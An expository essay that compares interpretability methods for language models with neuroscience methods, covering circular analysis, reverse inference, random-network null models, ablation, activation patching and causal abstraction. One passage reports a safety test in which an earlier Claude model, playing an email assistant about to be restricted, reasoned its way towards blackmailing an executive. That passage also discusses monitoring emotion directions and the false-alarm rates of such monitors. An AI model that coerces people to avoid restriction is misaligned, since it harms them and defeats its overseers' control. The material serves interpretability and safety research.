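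The same mistake can go unnoticed in a decoding analysis that appears to use held-out data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had scans of people judging whether objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They used the whole dataset to choose voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, but it did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

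The classifier was not trained on the test runs, but the researchers had used those runs to help choose its voxels. When they chose voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the judgement was no longer decodable, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So one of the two original findings was real, but the original analysis could not have shown which. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this general type in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think that all 57 papers' main claims were wrong.

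Interpretability researchers can easily make this mistake when choosing a layer. If a model has 48 layers, none of which encodes the property, and the test set has 100 sentences, the probe on each layer will score about 50%, give or take 5 points. If the layers' errors are independent, the best probe will score about 61% on average by chance, and a researcher who reports only that score will appear to have found the property. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the probes on one set of sentences, choosing the layer on a second, and measuring its accuracy on a third. The same precaution applies when choosing one feature from a sparse autoencoder.

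### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers who avoid both mistakes can still disagree, because an analysis involves many choices with no single right answer, such as how much to blur the images. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*), and each hypothesis was a yes-or-no question about activity in a particular brain region. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and they disagreed substantially about most of the hypotheses.

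The teams' results differed less than their yes-or-no answers suggest. *Go Figure* criticizes people who cite the disagreement for usually leaving out the study's other main finding, that many teams' maps were very similar before they applied a threshold. Much of the disagreement came from converting a continuous result to a yes or no. If the threshold is 3.1, a team that gets 3.0 will answer no and a team that gets 3.2 will answer yes, though their results are almost the same.

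Interpretability results also depend on such choices. In activation patching, a common method, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes. Hu and colleagues note that the results can vary with how the researcher alters the input and scores the output. Meloux and colleagues add that the circuit a researcher finds can change with minor details of the experiment. A single laboratory can imitate the 70 teams by running every defensible version of its analysis and reporting all the results, which neuroscientists call a multiverse analysis. This approach assumes that all the versions are valid, so agreement between them is not reassuring if they share a flaw.

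### Reverse inference

An fMRI experiment typically shows that a region becomes active when people do something or feel an emotion such as fear. Inferring that someone is afraid from activity in that region is called reverse inference, which Russell Poldrack identified as a problem for the field in 2006. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* explains that the inference is difficult because researchers have linked the same regions to several different functions.

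Bayes' rule shows how much a reverse inference is worth. Suppose a mental process occurs on 20% of occasions, and a region is active on 80% of the occasions with the process and 40% of those without it. Then:

P(process | active) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

The activity is evidence for the process, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%, but the process is still probably absent. If the region were active on only 5% of occasions without the process, the probability would rise to 80%. Experiments that only compare a task with rest provide little information about how often the region is active without the process, because they don't include most of the other things that might activate it.

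The inference has also failed in practice. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* reports that the brain regions most often studied for links between emotion and personality are not specific to negative states. Patterns of activity across the brain track momentary emotions better, but had no substantial association with neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions.

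Interpretability researchers make a reverse inference whenever they name a feature and then use the name to interpret its activity on a new text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

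These directions seem to follow meaning. When prompts differed only in how many milligrams of a painkiller someone had taken, the emotion directions' activity changed with the dose. The direction for "desperate" was active when a user described an eviction notice, and also when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used on an unfinished programming task.

In one safety test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that discovers an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. The "desperate" direction was strongly active while the assistant reasoned its way towards blackmail, but also when the model read the executive's own email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. The direction's activity alone does not show that the assistant was desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore interpret it as representing whichever emotion matters most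 for the text at that point, whoever has it. Adding the direction made blackmail more common, which shows that the model uses it, but not whose desperation it represents on a given occasion.

They also suggest monitoring models in use for strong activity in such directions, so the share of alarms that are false matters. Suppose, using invented rates, that the direction is active in 80% of conversations in which the assistant itself is acting desperately and 40% of the others. If the assistant acts desperately in 20% of tests designed to put it under pressure, an alarm would be right one time in three, as above. If it does so in only 1% of ordinary conversations, an alarm would be right about one time in 50. A label that works well on test transcripts may therefore be nearly useless in ordinary conversations, even if the feature behaves identically in both.

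### Networks with random weights

The salmon was a good test subject because nobody believed it was thinking. Interpretability researchers can get the same benefit from a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing. It serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Meloux and colleagues propose running the whole analysis on B randomised copies and calculating:

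p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

They tried this on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the probe can learn from its labelled examples which one goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random copies.

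A third experiment examined the popular claim that language models contain something like a map of the world. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, can predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its learned token vectors. Probes on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. By the last layer, probes did significantly better on the trained model than on the randomised one, so the trained layers do add information about location, but the token vectors already contain much of what the probes find.

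Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights, and an automated system for describing and scoring features rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Many features from a random network respond to a single word, which makes them easy to describe. High interpretability scores are therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

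Beating a random network is a weak test, as Meloux and colleagues acknowledge, and the right comparison depends on the question. To find out what one layer contributes, a researcher can randomise only that layer. Shuffling the labels shows whether the analysis finds patterns in noise. Comparing the network with a half-trained copy shows whether a property appeared early or late in training.

### Four kinds of failure

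Meloux and colleagues sort interpretability's failures into four kinds, which have different remedies. Estimation error is the familiar statistical kind, such as uncorrected tests and results that change with the random seed. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly. For example, if a network represents numbers around a circle, no single direction will describe that representation well. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, a researcher can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by taking a successful probe as proof that the network uses what the probe found.

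Corrections and larger samples deal with estimation error, and a suitable null model exposes many mismatched claims. None of these helps much with non-identifiability, which Meloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. A network may have two redundant pathways that produce the same answer, and collecting more of the same data will never show which one is "the" explanation. Meloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every explanation that fits and looking for interventions that would separate them. They also want researchers to state in advance which behaviour they are explaining, what form an explanation may take, and how they will score it. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses.

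Meloux and colleagues doubt that better methods will make these statistical checks unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes and adding random baselines, were themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. That seems right for probing, where researchers were using control tasks and random embeddings years before the paper appeared.

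### Which reforms carry over

Brain imaging's technical remedies remove the errors they were designed for. Correction eliminated the salmon's voxels, and independent selection brought the results from Kriegeskorte's random numbers back to chance while preserving a real effect. It is harder to say how much these remedies changed the field. Bennett told Live Science that only a minority of researchers were still reporting uncorrected results when the poster appeared, and a blogger for Scientific American credited the salmon study with changing how people thought about corrections. In *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017), two Nature journals committed to working with researchers on more reliable methods. But in 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues had shown that some widely used statistical procedures were themselves producing too many false positives, so corrections also need to be tested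 on data that contain no real effect.

Most of these remedies are easier to apply to networks than to brains because interpretability researchers can easily get new data, which also makes circular analysis hard to excuse. Random copies of a network are a better control than a dead fish because they share the trained network's architecture and process the same inputs. *A Path Already Walked* proposes borrowing more null models from research on brain networks, along with criteria for judging when each one has failed.

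Interpretability may have its greatest advantage over neuroscience in reverse inference. Neuroscientists can only estimate how often a brain region is active for other reasons, because they can't scan a person through everything that person might think or feel. A researcher who names a feature "desperation" can run the model on millions of ordinary conversations, have people or another model judge a random sample of them, and publish the false-alarm rate alongside the name.

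## Evidence from damaging and altering parts

Decoding can show that a network holds a piece of information, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and see how its behaviour changes. Neurologists used the same logic long before anyone could record from a neuron. In 1861 Paul Broca examined a man who seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and concluded that speaking depended on that area.

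Nobody can choose where a stroke does its damage. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that researchers who study people have to rely on such accidents or on magnetic pulses, which affect a fairly large area. In animals, they can switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics. In a network, they can change any activation they like, and they mostly do so in one of three ways:

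| In a brain | In a network | Change to the activation h |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation | Replace h with zero, or with its average over many inputs |
| Stimulation | Steering | Replace h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α a strength |
| No close equivalent | Activation patching | Replace h with its value from a run on another input |

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a part, and steering tests whether the part can cause it. Patching replaces one natural state of a part with another. To do this in an animal, an experimenter would have to record the exact state of a brain region and then recreate it there while the animal was doing something else.

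### Patching one sentence into another

Hanna and colleagues illustrate patching with grammatical agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". A researcher who wants to know which attention heads carry the number of the subject can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the "keys" sentence and calculate m, the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs.
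2. Run it on the "key" sentence, calculate m again, and save all the activations.
3. Run it on the "keys" sentence once more, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the "key" sentence.
4. Calculate m for this patched run, and work out the effect:

effect = (m_keys − m_patched) / (m_keys − m_key)

5. Repeat for the other heads.

In an invented example, m is 0.6 for "keys" and −0.4 for "key", and patching one head lowers it from 0.6 to 0.35. The effect is 0.25, so this head alone accounts for a quarter of the 1.0 difference between the sentences. Because the sentences differ only in the number of the subject, patching leaves whatever the head contributes about cabinets or prepositions much the same, while ablating the head would remove that too.

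Patching every connection separately would take too long in a large model. A common shortcut estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the sensitivity of m to that activation. This takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses, for all the connections together. Hanna and colleagues used a refined version of this shortcut to rank the connections, then tested the top ones as a group. They gave everything outside the group its activations from the "key" sentence and required the group to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance. For agreement, an average of 0.71% of the model's connections was enough. Removing parts one at a time cannot show that a group is sufficient, because a part can be necessary without being sufficient.

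### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists look for damage that impairs one ability and spares another, because damage that impairs everything reveals little about what the damaged part does. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. They have serious trouble with language, but their arithmetic, reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs remain largely intact.

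This is a single dissociation, and it may only mean that one task is harder. If language needed 80% of some general mental resource and arithmetic needed 40%, an injury that left 60% would impair language alone. A double dissociation, in which other patients lose arithmetic and keep language, rules out this explanation.

A double dissociation still does not prove that the brain has a separate module for each ability. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some damage mainly impaired its reading of concrete words and other damage mainly impaired its reading of abstract ones, although the network had no separate component for either. The effects also varied from one lesion to the next, which weakens conclusions based on one or two striking patients. Test results can also be hard to interpret, because even a simple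 arithmetic test requires the patient to understand the instructions.

Researchers can at least repeat a lesion in a network hundreds of times and report the whole range of effects. But the problem with tasks is worse in a language model, because every test is given as text.

### Localisers borrowed from brain imaging

Brain regions with the same function lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists often begin an experiment with a functional localiser, a short task used to find the relevant region in each volunteer. To find the language areas, they have people read sentences and strings of made-up words, then select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

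AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this localiser to 18 language models. They used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. Each number in the stream at each layer counted as one unit, so Llama 3 8B has 131,072 units. They selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences than for non-words. In ten of the models, they set those units to zero and gave the models standard tests of grammar and language understanding. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen units.

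Without its language units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead. Removing the most selective 0.125% of units lowered test scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences between any two conditions. Models also depend on these few units so heavily that just storing their values less precisely can be disastrous. Setting them to zero could therefore ruin a model's language along with everything else it does.

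Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a later study of grammar with similar methods. They localised the units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then ran the localiser again on grammatical sentences only, with a random half labelled "ungrammatical". If the localiser had been picking out units with huge activations, it should have selected many of the same units from two separate halves of this data. The overlap was 1.03%, about what chance would give, compared with 63–95% for the real grammatical contrasts. The effects of ablation also remained when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Outliers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the grammar units, though AlKhamissi and colleagues' sentence units did not go through the same checks.

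AlKhamissi and colleagues also concede that their result is not the kind of dissociation found in patients. A model without its language units can't understand any question, so it fails at every task, including arithmetic.

### Looking for theory of mind

Localisers for other abilities have had less success. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Its usual localiser compares stories about a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a mistaken representation, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about a mind. Another localiser compares hard problems with easy ones to find the brain's "multiple demand" network, which becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for theory of mind in four of ten models and for demanding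 problems in three.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then tested both localisers on 11 language models and five models that also process images. They added a second control, the units with the lowest activation. Removing the supposedly relevant units did no more damage than removing the controls, and on a mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the supposedly relevant ones. They also tried half of a double dissociation. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic localiser's units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind localiser's units, so the localisers had not separated the two abilities. The theory-of-mind localiser used only ten stories of each kind, which is enough for a brain scan but may be too few to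 choose among hundreds of thousands of units.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the interpretation of irony, hints and other things people mean but don't literally say. They used a much larger set of about 1,400 items, which GPT-5 wrote on the pattern of earlier brain-imaging materials. In one item, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In 20 models, the researchers used eight versions of the localiser to select up to 1% of units and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that responded almost identically to the two kinds of story.

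Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than removing the control units did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than when the control units were removed. Removing units with no apparent connection to theory of mind therefore did about three quarters as much damage. The results for pragmatics were similar, with a drop of 0.30, which was 0.07 more than the control.

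Contrary to one prediction, the damage to pragmatics was not reliably greater than the damage to performance on two general language tests. Only three of the eight localisers clearly or nearly beat their controls on both abilities. The localiser based on irony and deceit, which should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, was not one of them. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

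### Whether human categories fit a network

Removing the theory-of-mind units from some of these models harmed entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. The story about Tom's keys also involves an object that moves from one container to another, so a researcher who had started from entity tracking could have found units like these and given them a different name.

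Applying the name of a human faculty to a network is therefore a testable hypothesis about how the network divides up its work. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain separates formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and keeping track of a situation. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models by finding circuits for five formal and five functional tasks. If the models had a single system for formal language, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the typical overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, only slightly more than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones. The models' circuits may therefore differ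 in which kind of task they can perform, even if no distinct part of the model handles formal language.

Grammar itself gives a mixed answer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested 67 grammatical phenomena that linguists had already grouped into 12 categories. Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the average for individual models ranged from under 1 point to 21. They then compared which units the phenomena shared:

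| Linguists' category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun agreement ("these books") | 69% | 10% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 40% | 9% |
| Quantifiers | 2% | 3% |
| Irregular forms | 4% | 6% |

Agreement appears to be a real category for these models, but quantifiers do not, even though each phenomenon involving quantifiers is reliably associated with its own units. This test is informative because the linguists' categories could fail it, as some did.

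In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted the sparse autoencoder features of a small model into 270 groups, gave the groups names such as "Contradiction Analysis", and linked them to capabilities collected from earlier research. Suppressing the groups linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. This shows that the labels carry some information, but not that they are the best labels, because the suppression test did not include another way of grouping the same features.

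### When removing a part changes nothing

An ablation that has no effect may seem to prove that a part is unimportant. Suppose, however, that a network's output is the larger of two signals, and both are 5:

max(5, 5) = 5, max(0, 5) = 5, max(5, 0) = 5, max(0, 0) = 0

Removing either signal leaves the output at 5, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each cause is enough on its own. Removing both signals shows that they matter, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts. Raising either signal to 8 also shows that it matters, because the output rises to 8 too.

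The system that controls a monkey's rapid eye movements behaves much like this. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and temporary silencing in animals, reports that electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus triggers an eye movement. Removing one of the two areas impairs these movements only temporarily, but removing both causes a lasting impairment.

Language models can compensate for damage within a single run, which researchers call the hydra effect. Hu and colleagues report that when experimenters ablate an attention head, later parts often make up some of the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to the next. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and later parts add an extra 2 when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 1. A researcher can separate the head's own contribution from the compensation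 by holding the later parts at their original activations, in which case the score falls by the full 3.

### When removing a part changes too much

An experiment on songbirds illustrates the opposite error. Male zebra finches sing a learned courtship song, and a brain area called HVC generates its timing. A neighbouring area, Nif, sends signals to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug into it. The birds' songs degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. This seems to show that Nif helps to produce the song.

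But the researchers had already destroyed Nif permanently in five other birds. When those birds began to sing again two days after the surgery, their songs were almost unchanged. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practice. In recordings from another group of birds, activity in HVC dropped sharply immediately after damage to Nif, then returned to its old pattern over the following hours and days. HVC probably recovered in the same way in the five birds before they sang again. It could produce the song without Nif, but not while it was adjusting to the sudden loss of input.

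Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in rats they had trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex disrupted the skill, and so did stimulating it with light. Yet one of the same rats performed normally ten days after the researchers had destroyed its motor cortex. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, did not find the difference surprising, because the brain works on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

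Setting an artificial unit to zero can cause the same kind of error. Imagine a later unit that computes:

output = max(0, x + c − 4)

Here x carries the information, and c comes from another unit whose activation is always 4. The output normally equals x. The other unit carries no information, because its activation never changes. But if a researcher sets c to zero, the output is zero whenever x is below 4, so the unit seems to have carried the information. Replacing c with its average, 4, leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that the unit carries none. Patching also avoids the problem, because every value it inserts comes from a real input, although the network may never produce that combination of inserted and original activations by itself.

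The finches' HVC readjusted over two days, but a network's weights don't change after training, so the network can't recover over time from a zero ablation. Any self-repair has to happen during the same run. Ablation can therefore exaggerate a part's importance by disrupting the parts that depend on it, or understate it because other parts compensate. Both can happen in the same experiment, and we can't tell which has from the size of the effect alone.

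### Illusions about where something is

Patching has its own way of misleading people, especially when researchers patch a direction and not whole units. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues gave an example that is small enough to check by hand. A network receives a number x and has three hidden units. The first and third are equal to x, the second is always zero, and the output is:

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

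The network copies x to the output through the third unit. The first unit isn't connected to the output. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. If a researcher patches from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run, but only along the direction that points equally along the first and second units, the patch adds 2 to each of those units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

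The patch produces this output by using the information in a disconnected unit to switch on a pathway that is otherwise never active. Because the output is exactly what the other input would have produced, the patch misleadingly appears to have found where the network stores x. Patching the units one at a time gives the right answer, since only the third unit changes the output. Meloux and colleagues count the misleading result among the ways causal methods can produce convincing but wrong explanations.

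Even a correct location may not help much in changing a network. In 2022, researchers traced facts to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restoring the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring those layers often brought back the right answer, so they seemed like the best place to edit a fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this by editing the same facts in different layers. They found that a layer's tracing results were almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work.

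One reason may be that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution if it takes effect before the model produces its answer. A strong enough edit could therefore work even outside the layers where tracing shows that a fact normally has its effect.

Later evidence is mixed. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that when they optimised their edits, randomly chosen attention heads could work as well as those a localisation method had picked. This undermines the reverse inference, in which researchers take a successful edit as evidence of location. But in 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues reported that edits lasted better, and held up across different ways of asking the question, when they targeted the parts that retrieve a fact rather than simply those with the largest effect on the output. Location may guide edits better once researchers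 know what the part there does.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the method in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, is a formal test of whether a network carries out a proposed procedure. For a step S of the procedure and the activations h that are supposed to hold its value, the central condition is:

network(x, with h taken from x′) = procedure(x, with S taken from x′)

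This must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′. In the addition example, S is the subtotal. Researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. This test is harder to pass than an ablation because researchers must predict the new answer, not just that the old one will get worse.

The value of S may be spread over many units, so researchers first transform the activations into new coordinates, swap the values of one or more coordinates, and transform back. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, which assumes that the network represents S along straight directions. This assumption is not part of the definition of causal abstraction, and it fits some representations poorly, such as numbers arranged on a helix.

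Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, every network passes the test for every procedure, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the later layers can produce every possible output. The activations then contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can work out the subtotal by doing the addition itself, much as a large enough classifier could recognise a cat from the activity of a retina. After the swap, it can translate back into whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer.

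Their experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to ("Mary"). With flexible translations, a procedure for the task reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights. It could also be made to fit the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

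Restricting the test to linear translations avoids this, but the test will then miss anything the network represents in another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a translation to allow. But they also found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which may help. A researcher could therefore choose the permitted translations in advance and report how much better the trained network scores than a random copy. This still would not show that the procedure is the only one that fits, because two incompatible procedures can both score highly, as Meloux and colleagues warn.

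### From an observation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for getting from results like these to a claim about a mechanism. They add that every step depends on how researchers measure. Applied to an attention head that turned up when someone patched "key" into "keys", the principles come to this:

1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. The head may be the right thing to study, or it may be one piece of a larger group that does the work together.
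2. Separate information that is present from information that the network uses. A probe might read the subject's number from many heads that have no influence on the verb.
3. Separate causal relevance from causal role. The patch shows that the head matters, but the head might copy the number from "keys", or it might stop the nearer noun, "cabinet", from determining the verb. If it only copies the number, changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not affect what it contributes.
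4. Separate the roles of parts from how the parts are organised. Two heads that both copy the number could work in sequence, act as backups for each other, or each correct the other's errors.
5. Look for what stays the same in other conditions and other networks, and then reconsider the choice of part.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the wait was over. Each side can therefore maintain the plan, and an intact side can restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether that side recovered by itself or with help from the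 other.

For the fifth principle, Hu and colleagues cite research on language models in which a circuit's procedure stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the attention heads that carried it out changed. In such cases, a list of heads describes only one model at one point in training, so the procedure is the better candidate for an explanation.

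## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers who follow these principles still can't check their conclusions against a known answer, because nobody fully knows how any brain or large language model works. But they can try the same methods on a system that people do understand. If a method misleads them there, they have little reason to trust it on systems where nobody can check the results. Success is less informative, since a method that works on an easy system may fail on a hard one. Failure is also less informative if the known system is unusually difficult for that method, and critics have made this objection to the most famous test.

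### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined colleagues shooting metal particles at identical radios to see which damaged parts caused which faults. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate every transistor while the chip ran a game.

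Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. An arithmetic unit then adds them. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

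In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

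The other analyses also produced results that looked meaningful:

| Analysis | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types, such as ones that store a value | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
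| Correlate pairs among 64 transistors | Mostly very weak correlations | The group as a whole is strongly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In *Pitfall*, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic, on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
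| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Most of these patterns were real, so stricter statistics would not have solved this problem. The analyses missed the hierarchy from transistors to adders to instructions. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, for example by making it do only addition. They could also have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Causal abstraction is one way to do this search, but a researcher has to propose the adder first.

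### Whether a chip is a fair test

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the experiment showed. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond differently on different occasions, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip.

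Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part and always behaves the same way, and researchers can run any experiment on it. If it had spare circuits, for instance, lesions would be harder to interpret.

Sejnowski's better objection is that a chip's software is separate from its hardware. *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* differ in the program on the cartridge, so nobody should have expected to find that difference in the transistors. A brain stores what it has learned in its connections, and a trained network stores it in its weights, so a lesion to either could remove something specific to one task. This weakens the lesion experiment as a guide to brains and networks. The objection doesn't account for the failure of the other analyses, which also didn't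 explain the adders and registers, even though these are hardware.

Jonas and Kording also describe their test as a check on the naive use of these methods. A team that designed each experiment in response to the last might have learned more. The results show that the standard analyses are not enough by themselves, even with unlimited data, but they do not show that the analyses are useless.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

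Biologists have had a basic wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but it has not been enough to explain the worm's behaviour. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons and the male has 385, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019). *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) described a major gap that had remained in the map of the nerve cord.

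Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons and compared the results with its wiring diagram. They immobilised 113 worms, used light to activate single neurons, and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head, and 1,310 pairs (6%) met a strict standard for a reliable signal. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more, but it predicted the size of each response less accurately than using the average for every pair would have. Agreement improved but was still poor when they fitted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to the data.

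One reason is that neurons also signal by releasing chemicals that drift to neurons they aren't directly connected to, sometimes producing a response in less than a second. In mutant worms with defects in this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better.

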